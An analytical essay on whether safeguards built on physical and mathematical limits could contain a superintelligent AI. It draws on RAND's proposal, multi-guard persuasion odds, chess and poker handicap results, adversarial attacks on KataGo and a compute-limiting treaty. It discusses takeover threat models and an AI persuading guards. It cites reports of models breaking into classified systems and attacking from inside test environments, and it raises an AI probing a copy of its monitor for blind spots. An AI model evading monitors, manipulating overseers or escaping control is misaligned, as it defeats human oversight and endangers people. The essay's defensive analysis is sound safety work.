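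### The ciphers in use today

At the end of November 2026, rumours spread that an AI had broken 2048-bit RSA, which protects online banking. Anyone who had done so could have proved it by publishing the factors of a 2,048-bit number that has been a public challenge for decades, but nobody did. That doesn't rule out a secret break, but Metz reported in early December that no one had cracked it, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*.

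On 30 November, Anthropic announced an attack on lattice cryptography, which hides information in grids of points with many dimensions. Two recent American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices because a large quantum computer would break RSA. A group of cryptographers reviewed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a quantum computer, and against even the smallest versions of the two standards it would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations, many more than previously known attacks. It matters because security would grow much more slowly than anyone had thought if designers enlarged the standards in a certain way. The reviewers expect improvements to the attack soon and can't tell whether these will threaten real keys.

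Anthropic also said that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Failing to find an attack is evidence of security only if people know how hard the attackers tried, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they couldn't break and how hard they tried on each. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that attacks by the best AI models were the only thing that would make people trust cryptography more (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

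### How far this carries over to AI safety

Cryptographers' methods apply unchanged to safeguards that consist of encryption, and RAND's proposal relies on this. For most other safeguards, the first difficulty is deciding what counts as a break. Anyone can check a claimed factorization by multiplying the two primes, but whether an AI has manipulated someone is a matter of judgement. Naor gives no grade to assumptions where it isn't clear whether the attacker has won. The claim that a well-behaved AI has a hidden aim resembles the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, because both concern what is inside a program, which its output alone may not reveal.

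Solving a factoring puzzle is also harmless, yet as hard as breaking a real key of the same size. When volunteers factor a challenge number, they show that bank keys of that size are weak without anyone losing money. For some problems, a theorem proves this link between puzzles and real cases. Anyone trying to find a secret exponent, as in the knowledge-of-exponent example, can convert the problem into a random one of the same kind, so a method that solves random puzzles also solves every real case. AI safety has no theorem that connects escaping from a test environment with escaping from a data centre, so an AI might fail at one and succeed at the other.

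Cryptographers also expect some of their schemes to be broken and prepare for it. CIRG recommends combining methods that depend on different mathematics and building systems that let operators quickly replace a broken method. HAWK's failure did no damage because nobody relied on it yet. An AI company can do the same with a filter or a monitor, as long as people are still in control after it fails. If a safeguard's first failure could be fatal, the evidence has to come from weaker versions, as it did with HAWK-256, and somebody has to justify applying that evidence to the full-strength version.

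Even a 256-bit key gives no protection if an AI persuades an employee to reveal it. In 2003, Naor noted the common view that the human user is the weakest link, and asked whether cryptographers could base security on falsifiable assumptions about what people can do.

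## RAND's proposal to build safeguards on physical and mathematical limits

Encryption lets a defender with a laptop hold off an attacker with a warehouse full of computers. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), want to extend that advantage to other defences. They hypothesize that even a superintelligence would be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers could use those limits to build safeguards that work well enough. Such safeguards might "deny, delay, and expose" a hostile AI's actions, though they don't promise a perfect defence.

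RAND offers its proposal as an alternative to the view that a superintelligence would be all but omnipotent, for which it cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book doesn't go that far, since Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that a superintelligence must obey the laws of physics. They and RAND disagree about how much those laws would prevent it from doing.

Vermeer began as a sceptic. In Scientific American, he describes how he and two others, an engineer and a mathematician, set aside their doubts and tried to work out in detail how AI could cause human extinction. The safeguards hypothesis builds on earlier RAND work about fundamental limits, probably the 2025 paper *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, which is listed on RAND's page for Edward Geist.

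### Four parts of a safeguard

Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow four terms from security engineering. Primitives are basic building blocks that rest on physics or mathematics. Protocols define how the primitives work together, practices keep the protocols usable in the real world, and a threat model describes precisely what the attacker can do. For a bank card, the primitive is a random PIN that nobody can calculate. The protocol locks the card after three wrong tries, and one practice is not writing the PIN on the card. The threat model might be a thief who has the card but can't open its chip.

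A law of nature can protect the idealized method behind a safeguard, but not the equipment that carries it out. Quantum key distribution, for example, lets two people create a secret key from single particles of light, and an eavesdropper who measures the particles inevitably disturbs them. Yet in 2010 researchers showed that they could copy the whole key from two commercial systems without being noticed or breaking any law of physics, because the real detectors didn't behave like the ideal ones in the proofs.

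### Alice, Bob and AIvan

In the proposal's main example, Alice sends Bob a message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. AIvan's assumed powers grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob add a defence each time. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's summary gives all four defences but only the first and last powers, so the two middle powers in the table are inferred from the defences.

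| AIvan's assumed power | Defence | Limit behind it | What would refute the claim that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds keys stored on a networked computer | Move the keys offline | Physical: information needs something to carry it | AIvan gets a key from offline storage |
| Picks up stray radio signals | A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves | Physical: metal weakens a signal by an amount that engineers can measure | A receiver outside detects a signal above the stated strength |
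| Has a quantum computer | Post-quantum algorithms | Computational: a hardness assumption | A fast method of attack, such as the one that weakened HAWK |
| Invents new physics | A one-time pad made from true randomness | Informational: the encrypted text gives no evidence about the message | A pattern in the key, a reused page or a leaked copy |

A single event could refute any of the first three claims. The one-time pad is different because its secrecy is a theorem, so only its conditions can fail. Those conditions depend partly on physics. New physics could reveal a pattern in a source of numbers that everyone thought was random, or provide a way to read a sealed key from a distance.

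The layers also add less protection than it might seem, because one attack can defeat several of them. AIvan doesn't have to break the post-quantum algorithm if it can steal the key, and a theft from the same room would also defeat the one-time pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater say that each layer makes the attack take more time, computing power or energy, and increases the chance that someone will detect it. That is plausible, but it needs numbers. A defence that delays AIvan by a week is enough if Alice's message has to stay secret for a day, but nearly useless if it has to stay secret for thirty years.

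How well a limit on bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave a system, works as a safeguard depends on how much data has to get out. At one bit a second, copying a terabyte of data out of a building would take about 250,000 years. A 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes, and a thousand-character message to a guard would take about two hours. The same limit could therefore stop a large AI model from copying itself out but do almost nothing to protect a password.

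### Several people who must all agree

Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as "side channels", meaning ways of getting round a protocol without breaking it. They hypothesise that an AI can't count on persuading someone, and that trying exposes it to detection. They recommend requiring several people to authorise an action, or splitting a secret among them.

Splitting a secret relies on the same mathematics as the one-time pad. Suppose the code for a door is 7315. One guard gets a random number, 2841, and the other gets 4474, the number that must be added to it to make the code. (If the random number is larger than the code, the second number is chosen so that the last four digits of the sum are the code.) Either number alone fits all 10,000 possible codes equally well, so an AI that has persuaded only one guard has learned nothing about the code, however much it can calculate, and still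 has to persuade the other.

Extra guards help more if they fail for separate reasons. In this table, the AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one guard.

| How the guards' failures are related | Chance that all three give in |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% |
| There is a 2% chance that the AI finds an argument that works on everyone; otherwise independent | 2% |
| Whatever persuades one persuades them all | 10% |

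In the middle row, ten guards would be barely better than three, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared argument. RAND's report, quoted in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that AIvan's chance can be "reliably made into a vanishingly small chance of success". That is true only if the guards' failures are close to independent, and they may not be if the guards have the same training, read the same messages and fear the same boss.

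Detection matters because an AI can keep trying. If it has a 0.1% chance of success each time and can try a thousand times without anyone reacting, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose that it approaches the three guards in turn, ending each attempt at the first refusal. Half of the guards who refuse report it, and the operators then shut it down. Even with unlimited attempts, its chance of ever succeeding is about 0.2%, compared with about 18% if there were one guard. These figures assume that earlier attempts don't change the odds of later ones and that the operators can still shut the AI down.

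The best-known evidence about persuasion comes from the AI box experiments that Yudkowsky ran more than twenty years ago. He played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and according to the Forum commentary he often won, though not always. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody can tell whether what worked on one gatekeeper would have worked on another. Researchers could test that directly by trying an AI on groups of three people. If it persuades 10% of people individually and their failures are independent, all three should give in in about one group in a thousand, so a rate of fifty in a thousand would refute independence.

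### Pinball and the limits of prediction

In AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue that chaos makes some future events impossible for any intelligence to predict. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in how it starts grow rapidly into large ones. In their example, a pinball that hits a round pin slightly further to the left leaves at a slightly different angle, so it hits the next pin in a noticeably different place.

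Suppose each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's predicted position by ten. If someone knows the position to within a millimetre, the error reaches ten centimetres after two bounces, and they can no longer tell which pin the ball will hit next. If they know it to within the width of an atom, about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, the error reaches ten centimetres after nine bounces. A measurement ten million times as precise therefore extends the prediction by only seven bounces. More computing power doesn't help, because the calculation can't be more accurate than the measurement it starts from. The precision of the measurement is also limited. For an 80-gram ball, quantum uncertainty alone would end the prediction after roughly 16 bounces, and heat and stray air currents would end it sooner.

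This would refute a claim that a superintelligence could foresee everything, but an AI may not need to. When the essay appeared on LessWrong as *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader replied that human brains can do specific and improbable things, such as getting people to the moon or keeping them alive in Antarctica, despite any chaos in their neurons. Engineers can build an aeroplane that corrects its course without predicting every gust that will hit it. A good pinball player traps the ball on a flipper and starts again from a known position, and the machine's owner can open it and put the ball anywhere.

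Chaos therefore limits an AI most when its plan depends on one long-range forecast and can't be corrected along the way. It also limits the people defending against the AI, who can't predict the AI's effects on the world either. Defenders benefit more reliably when they create the unpredictability themselves. For example, if they use a physical random number generator to choose guards' shifts or inspection times, an AI can't calculate them beforehand, though it may still learn them from someone who knows the schedule.

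### Hard problems that an AI can avoid

Complexity theorists also have results about how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) objects that "intelligence" has no technical definition, whereas computational hardness does, and wants to use hard problems as obstacles for AI. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues instead that complexity theory sets no practical bound on what an AI or a human can do. The theory's results are mostly about methods that must solve every case of a problem, at any size, without error.

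The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, shows that a problem can be hard in general and still be solved well enough in practice. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible trips, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every list. But in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, and for a map of 1.9 million places, researchers have a route that they know is within about 0.05% of the shortest. Either result would be good enough for a delivery company, and an AI planning an attack wouldn't need the best possible plan either.

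Theorists also usually ignore constant factors, which can decide a real contest. If two agents use methods that both take *n*<sup>2</sup> steps but one runs a thousand times faster, the methods count as equal in theory, but the faster agent finishes a day of the other's work in under two minutes. A small advantage can also add up over many decisions. Someone who wins 51% of even-money bets has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 of them. The same theorems apply to human brains and computers, and they give no reason to think that human ability is close to the maximum.

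But some problems leave an attacker without a useful approximation. A key that is right in 255 of its 256 bits doesn't decrypt the message, and if an AI gets a million times more computing power, the longest key it can find by trying every possibility grows by only about 20 bits. Encryption has this strength because the defender chose the problem, picked a random case of it and accepts only the exact answer. Adams's obstacles would need the same features, but few things that people want to protect have them. Nobody can put a power station's staff or a country's food supply behind such a problem.

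### Safeguards that have already failed

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* distinguishes between containing an AI at its source and stopping it when it tries to do harm. RAND takes the second approach. According to the commentary, a major advantage of this approach is that, if it worked, it would also protect people from criminals or governments using AI, and from a freely available model whose safety training someone had removed.

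But several safeguards RAND recommends have already failed against humans. Iran's uranium centrifuges were protected by an air gap, meaning they had no connection to an outside network, yet the Stuxnet computer worm damaged them around 2010. Even the best cage or cipher doesn't protect against a manipulated insider. The commentary therefore rejects RAND's statement that many existing safeguards "might be sufficient" against an arbitrarily intelligent AI.

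Current AI models provide more evidence that safeguards can fail. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) quotes the head of America's National Security Agency as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of its classified systems in hours. The quotation does not specify how much access the model had at the start. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, reports that Anthropic's systems have also launched cyberattacks from inside the UK AI Security Institute's test environments.

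These cases show that existing safeguards are unreliable as people use them today, but they don't show that the underlying limits have failed. Stuxnet crossed the air gap on a physical object, most likely a USB stick, and a defender can respond by controlling what enters the building. But an attacker needs only one weak point, and a modern country has a huge number of them. If 1,000 facilities each had an independent 0.1% chance of falling to an AI, the chance that at least one would fall would be about 63%.

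How much that matters depends on what an attacker could do with one facility. The Forum commentary describes a hypothetical AI that kills 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, and frightens the rest into submission. To prevent that, governments would have to secure weapons, food, water, nuclear plants and self-driving cars, among other things. A defence that works for Alice's one message doesn't show that anyone could secure all of these.

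It would also take time. NIST began its search for quantum-resistant encryption in 2016 and published its first main standards in 2024, and organisations then had to start replacing their old systems. RAND's report calls for repeated, thorough re-evaluation of security, but according to the Forum commentary this would be far too slow if AI improved quickly. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe an exercise that Vermeer helped to run. Many participants thought current capabilities were insufficient to respond to the cyberattack in their scenario, and that a response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was behind it. They wanted stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan before any crisis. These were opinions about an imaginary attack, but the advice is compatible with the safeguards hypothesis if somebody acts on it early enough.

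### Science that the defenders don't have

No threat model can list an attack that depends on an undiscovered phenomenon, but *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that better physics would be unlikely to overturn the laws already known. A superintelligence would still need a source of energy, because energy is conserved, and its engines would still have limited efficiency. However well designed, an engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of that heat into work.

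That is a good reason to trust a safeguard that depends only on something a well-tested law forbids, but a weaker reason to trust a list of what an attacker could do within the laws. In 1930, conservation of energy was as secure as it is now, but an engineer designing a shelter to withstand the largest explosion anyone could make would have planned for chemical explosives. Fifteen years later, the fission of about a kilogram of uranium destroyed much of Hiroshima with the force of roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT. The bomb was consistent with the laws physicists knew in 1930 but used a process they hadn't yet discovered.

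### Is the hypothesis testable?

The hypothesis, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater state it, is very hard to refute. It asserts that some reliable safeguard is feasible, so if one fails, supporters of the hypothesis can say a better one would have worked. The claim that a superintelligence would find some way round every safeguard is similarly hard to refute. Vermeer and Heitzenrater make refutation harder still by writing that limits "could" help and "might" be sufficient, and by not saying how long a safeguard has to hold or how often it may fail. They do call it a hypothesis, and say the next task is to formalise and test it.

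*Option control*, an essay about limiting which actions are open to an AI, describes a rival hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. Nobody can test this directly without a superintelligence, but the two hypotheses suggest different trends as AI models become more capable. If RAND is right, some safeguards should hold about as well against each new model as against the last, because they rely on limits that intelligence doesn't change. If the rival hypothesis is right, the safeguards' failure rates should rise, or attackers should keep finding ways around them.

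Researchers could publish their predictions before each new model is released, then test it with the same time, equipment and access as its predecessor. The new model's guesses at a random PIN should succeed no more often, and a Faraday cage should weaken a radio signal by the same amount. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect that human guards will be as hard to persuade. If the proportion of trios of guards that gave in rose from 0.1% to 5% over three generations of models, that would count heavily against relying on human guards, even if the cage still worked perfectly.

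## Board games and poker: what superhuman players cannot do

The rules of a game list every legal move, so people can sometimes prove what no opponent could do, however clever. But nobody can list everything an AI might say to a guard. There are also thousands of recorded games between players of very unequal strength, including some in which the stronger player started at a disadvantage.

### A strategy that never loses at checkers

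Checkers (draughts on an eight-by-eight board) has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their proof includes a strategy for each side that gets at least a draw against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power, because it has a good enough reply to every legal move.

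The proof worked from both ends of the game. Computers first found the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, 39 trillion positions in all. Another program searched forward from the start until its lines of play reached positions with known results. It could skip most games because a strategy for Black needs only one good move at each turn, though it must answer every reply by White. If each side always had ten legal moves, the first six moves could go a million ways, but Black's strategy would have to cover only a thousand of them. The forward search looked at about 10<sup>14</sup> positions, or one in five million of those possible in the game.

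Marion Tinsley, the greatest human checkers player, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, but he could still have lost the next one. The proof that checkers is a draw with perfect play guarantees that a program following its strategy will never lose.

Some proofs show that a strategy exists without showing what it is. In Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, mathematicians know that the first player can always win, but on large boards nobody knows how. A similar proof about RAND's hypothesis would settle whether a reliable safeguard is possible, but engineers would still have to find one.

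### Poker and exploitability

Even a perfect poker player loses many hands, because the cards are partly luck, so a guarantee has to be about averages. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average result falls below the game's value (what perfect play would earn) against the opponent best suited to beating it. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, will lose on average a quarter of the stake per round to an opponent who always plays paper, so that strategy's exploitability is 0.25.

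In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), an extended version of a 2015 paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a nearly perfect strategy for a form of two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. Their program, Cepheus, played against itself. At each decision point, it tracked how much more it would have earned by folding, calling or raising, and shifted towards the actions that would have earned more. The computation took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

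Cepheus's exploitability, the average amount it would lose to the best possible opponent, is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is a forced bet that serves as the unit of stakes, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750 thousandths per hand.) This figure comes from a separate calculation of the best possible reply to Cepheus across the whole game, given the probabilities of all its actions. An opponent with unlimited computing power could do no better than that reply. The bound assumes that the opponent can't see Cepheus's cards or predict its random choices, so it wouldn't hold against someone who used a hidden camera to see the cards.

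A lifetime of play might not be enough to detect the remaining flaw. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over that lifetime has a standard deviation of 5 ÷ √61,000,000, or about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. The best possible opponent would win an average of 0.986 thousandths per hand, about one and a half standard deviations above zero, and so would still have a 6% chance of finishing behind. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially" solved.

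Earlier poker programs show how little we can learn from ordinary matches. The 2008 version of Hyperborean lost 22.5 thousandths per hand to Cepheus, and the 2009 version lost slightly less, 18.9. Anyone who looked only at these results would have thought the program had become harder to beat. But its exploitability, the most a specialised opponent could win from it, had risen from 267 thousandths per hand to 441. An AI safeguard could get worse in the same way while its results against the usual testers improved.

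### Chess with pieces missing

Nobody has solved chess, although most games between top engines end in draws, according to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026). People therefore have to measure how large a handicap makes up for a difference in skill. Chess players state skill as an Elo rating. If a player's rating is *D* points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

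expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

The blogger titotal, an amateur with a rating of about 1100, tried this in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. The engine Stockfish 14 has a rating of about 3549, so *D* is 2,449 and titotal's expected score with equal material is about one in 1.3 million. But when Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten, by avoiding gross blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, the human starts with 39 points of material against 30. After both sides lose their knights and bishops, the count is 27 against 18, so the same nine points make a bigger difference.

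When Stockfish played without its two bishops, titotal won two games out of four. Removing a rook instead helped much less, and titotal needed about fifty games to get one win. A rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, so Stockfish could play the opening on nearly equal terms.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. The experiment does refute the idea that the more intelligent side wins from any starting position. But Stockfish was an easy opponent for this purpose, because it chooses moves on the assumption that the other side will reply perfectly. If every move loses against perfect replies, that assumption gives it little help in finding the move that a human is most likely to get wrong.

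Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, now has versions trained to play with missing pieces against strong but fallible humans. They avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* beat Stockfish 16 on the first attempt when it played without a rook, but reported "getting crushed" by Leela when it played without its queen.

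These versions have improved quickly. In March 2024 the ordinary Leela, starting without a knight, lost 3–7 to the grandmaster David Navara, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. A version trained for such games then beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, 9.5–4.5. By July 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, had lost matches of games lasting a few minutes to Leela without a knight (14–2) and without a rook (9.5–4.5), and had drawn a match of even faster games against Leela without its queen (Kaufman 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

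Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to achieve a winning score over 30 fast games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at this speed, succeeded, with a total score of 20–14.

Humans do much better with more time to think. In January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, then 60, beat Leela 4.5–3.5 when it played without a knight and he had an hour per game. That November, players in Jerusalem with an average rating of 2166 had 90 minutes each against Leela, which played without a rook. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Every human who won had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

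The table gives the rating at which a human would score about 50%. It takes Leela's own rating as 3,600.

| Missing pieces | Engine and conditions | Human rating for an even score | Rating gap that the handicap offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bishops | Stockfish 14, one second a move | 1100 | 2,450 |
| Rook | Leela, 90-minute games | 2400 | 1,200 |
| Knight | Leela, 90-minute games | 2600 | 1,000 |
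| Rook | Leela, three-minute games | 2900 | 700 |

These gaps are rough, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, and the first row is based on four games. Still, the two rook rows show that slower games were worth about 500 points to the humans. A handicap's value also depends on the player who receives it. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the Leela games, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (one title below grandmaster), but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. Similarly, the value of humanity's advantage in people and factories over a hostile AI would depend on how well people could use it.

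More computing power doesn't always help the engine. *Search-contempt* (2025) found that Leela played better as it examined more positions per move, but only up to about 800 positions when it started without a queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Beyond that, it began to play like an ordinary engine, which is worse in these games. Changing the search method added 150 rating points against humans, so at that stage the search method was limiting its play.

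### Hoel's no-win positions

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than humans at everything they do. It would beat anyone at chess from the normal starting position. But if it had only its king and pawns, Hoel thinks that even he, an unpractised player, would beat it easily, because it would have no good moves.

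Some chess positions are lost no matter how intelligent the player is, provided the opponent knows how to win them. Exhaustive analysis has shown that a player with a king and queen against a lone king can force checkmate within ten moves when it is their turn. But an opponent who doesn't know the method may let the lone king escape with a draw, so whether a position is hopeless in practice depends on both players. In the 2026 challenge, Leela scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong players despite giving up a queen for a knight, which Kaufman calls a "resignable position".

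Hoel next considers StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies. He thinks great human players would probably beat a superintelligence consistently if it had to start 30 seconds late. That would be easy to test with existing programs, but he doesn't cite any games played with that handicap. He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which one agent has to defeat every nation on Earth, and says that no strategy could win it consistently. He argues that humanity is too large and chaotic, and that an agent that can't predict next week's weather can't plan how to conquer it.

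One of Hoel's readers replied that a plan that works under any conditions doesn't require prediction, and that his argument depends heavily on the word "consistently". An AI that failed 99 times in 100 would not be winning consistently, but its one success could still be fatal. Another reader thought people would give up control by letting AI make more and more of their decisions. In that case the AI would not start as a lone agent. Hoel's argument refutes the claim that a superintelligence could win from any position, but it doesn't establish what position a real one would be in.

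### What more computing power buys

When both players start from equal positions, strength grows fairly regularly with computing power. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play Hex and found that he could calculate the computing power needed from the board size and the desired strength. Each tenfold increase in training added about the same number of Elo points, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the gain was the same for every board size.

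Jones suggests that each program may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its computing power, and that the program that picks the better strategy wins. If so, a program with twice its opponent's computing power should win two games out of three, and one with ten times as much should win ten out of eleven, a gap of 400 Elo points. A program that is 1,200 points behind would then need a thousand times as much computing power to catch up.

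He also found that a program could make up for less training by calculating more during play. This works because during play it only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to prepare it for every position it might meet.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. DeepMind's programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were well below the strength that the paper's curve predicted. If the same law holds for Go and chess, which is uncertain, neural networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better after the same training time. So even with a fixed amount of computing power, strength depends on how the designers divide it.

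The growth can't continue forever in every game. A program with a trillion times more computing power could still do no better than draw against the proven checkers strategy.

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The Elo formula assumes that strength lies on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) reported an exception in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an attacker that beats KataGo, the strongest public Go program, but loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats the best humans.

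The attacker trained by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it could query KataGo's neural network to predict replies while planning its moves. An early version used only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won by getting KataGo to end the game while behind on points. This attack worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search, but a rule against passing too early stopped it completely.

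Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, using the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

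Extra search reduced the weakness but did not remove it. KataGo's search uses its neural network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates the ring as safe, examining more positions mostly repeats the mistake, unless the search goes deep enough to reach the capture. With 4,096 positions examined per move, a setting far above human level, KataGo lost 97% of games. With ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72%. The attacker examined only 600 positions per move, and increasing that number did not help it.

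In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two attempts to repair the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to the program's training, and the team trained its own version through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. Each defence worked against the attacks it had trained on, but new attackers beat both.

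| Version of KataGo | Positions it examined per move | Attacker's training, as a share of KataGo's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 14% | 97% |
| Original, 2022 | 10 million | 14% | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | under 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |

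The attacker in the third row used a new trick without a ring. The fourth-row attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, so search was a good defence against some attacks. A third defence used a different type of neural network, but the new program still lost 78% of games to a ring attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program then meets only opponents that choose moves the way it does. They tested networks up to May 2024, so later ones may be more robust.

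These results might encourage people who have to defend against a superintelligence, since it too may have blind spots that a weaker opponent can exploit. But to find KataGo's, Wang and colleagues needed a frozen copy that they could play against as often as they liked. An AI company has such copies of its own models. If an AI obtained a copy of the program that monitors it, it could search for the monitor's blind spots in the same way.

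### When there is no fixed board

Real conflicts have no fixed list of legal moves, so an AI could use tactics that board games don't allow, such as having its opponent attacked. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side. Bostrom's treacherous turn also has no counterpart in chess, where both players know when the game begins and can see which pieces are missing.

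The guarantees from checkers and poker therefore carry over only where engineers can build a system with rules nearly as fixed as a game's. A bank card's limit of three tries comes close, as long as the thief can't open the chip. The figures for chess handicaps don't carry over, because nobody knows what would correspond to a queen. titotal doubts that 30% more people would be enough of an advantage, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. But if people caught an AI early, it might still depend on them for electricity and servers, which would be a far larger handicap.

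The games' lesson about testing also applies outside games, where an attacker has more options and is therefore at least as hard to stop. An early version of Leela without its queen was about even with players rated 1800 on the website Lichess (Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*). By December 2025, Leela Chess Zero reported that a human needed to be close to international master level to break even. Faster games explain part of the difference, but the engine had also learned to play against humans from a losing position. Testing a safeguard only against an AI trained for other work could underestimate an attacker, just as judging queen odds by playing Stockfish would underestimate Leela.

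## Denying computing power to an AI

Resource denial means keeping chips, energy, money or network access from an AI or its makers. Taking away an AI's chips is the nearest equivalent to taking away a chess engine's queen. Whether resource denial works depends heavily on timing, because training an AI takes far more chips than running it. Peter Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that only a few can run the finished model. (He works at MIRI. The critic of MIRI in earlier sections is Matthew Barnett.) Governments would have to watch a limited number of enormous buildings before a dangerous AI exists, but would have to find machines that fit in a cupboard once a copy has escaped.

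### MIRI's draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They belong to MIRI's governance team and think disaster is likely, but they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify the treaty.

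The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetical operations that anyone may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> | Allowed without approval |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The treaty would limit legal runs to about a hundredth of that. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep using it and other existing models, but nobody could train another at that scale.

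To enforce the limits, countries would move their AI chips into monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 would need about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but only two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 25,000 such chips three months.

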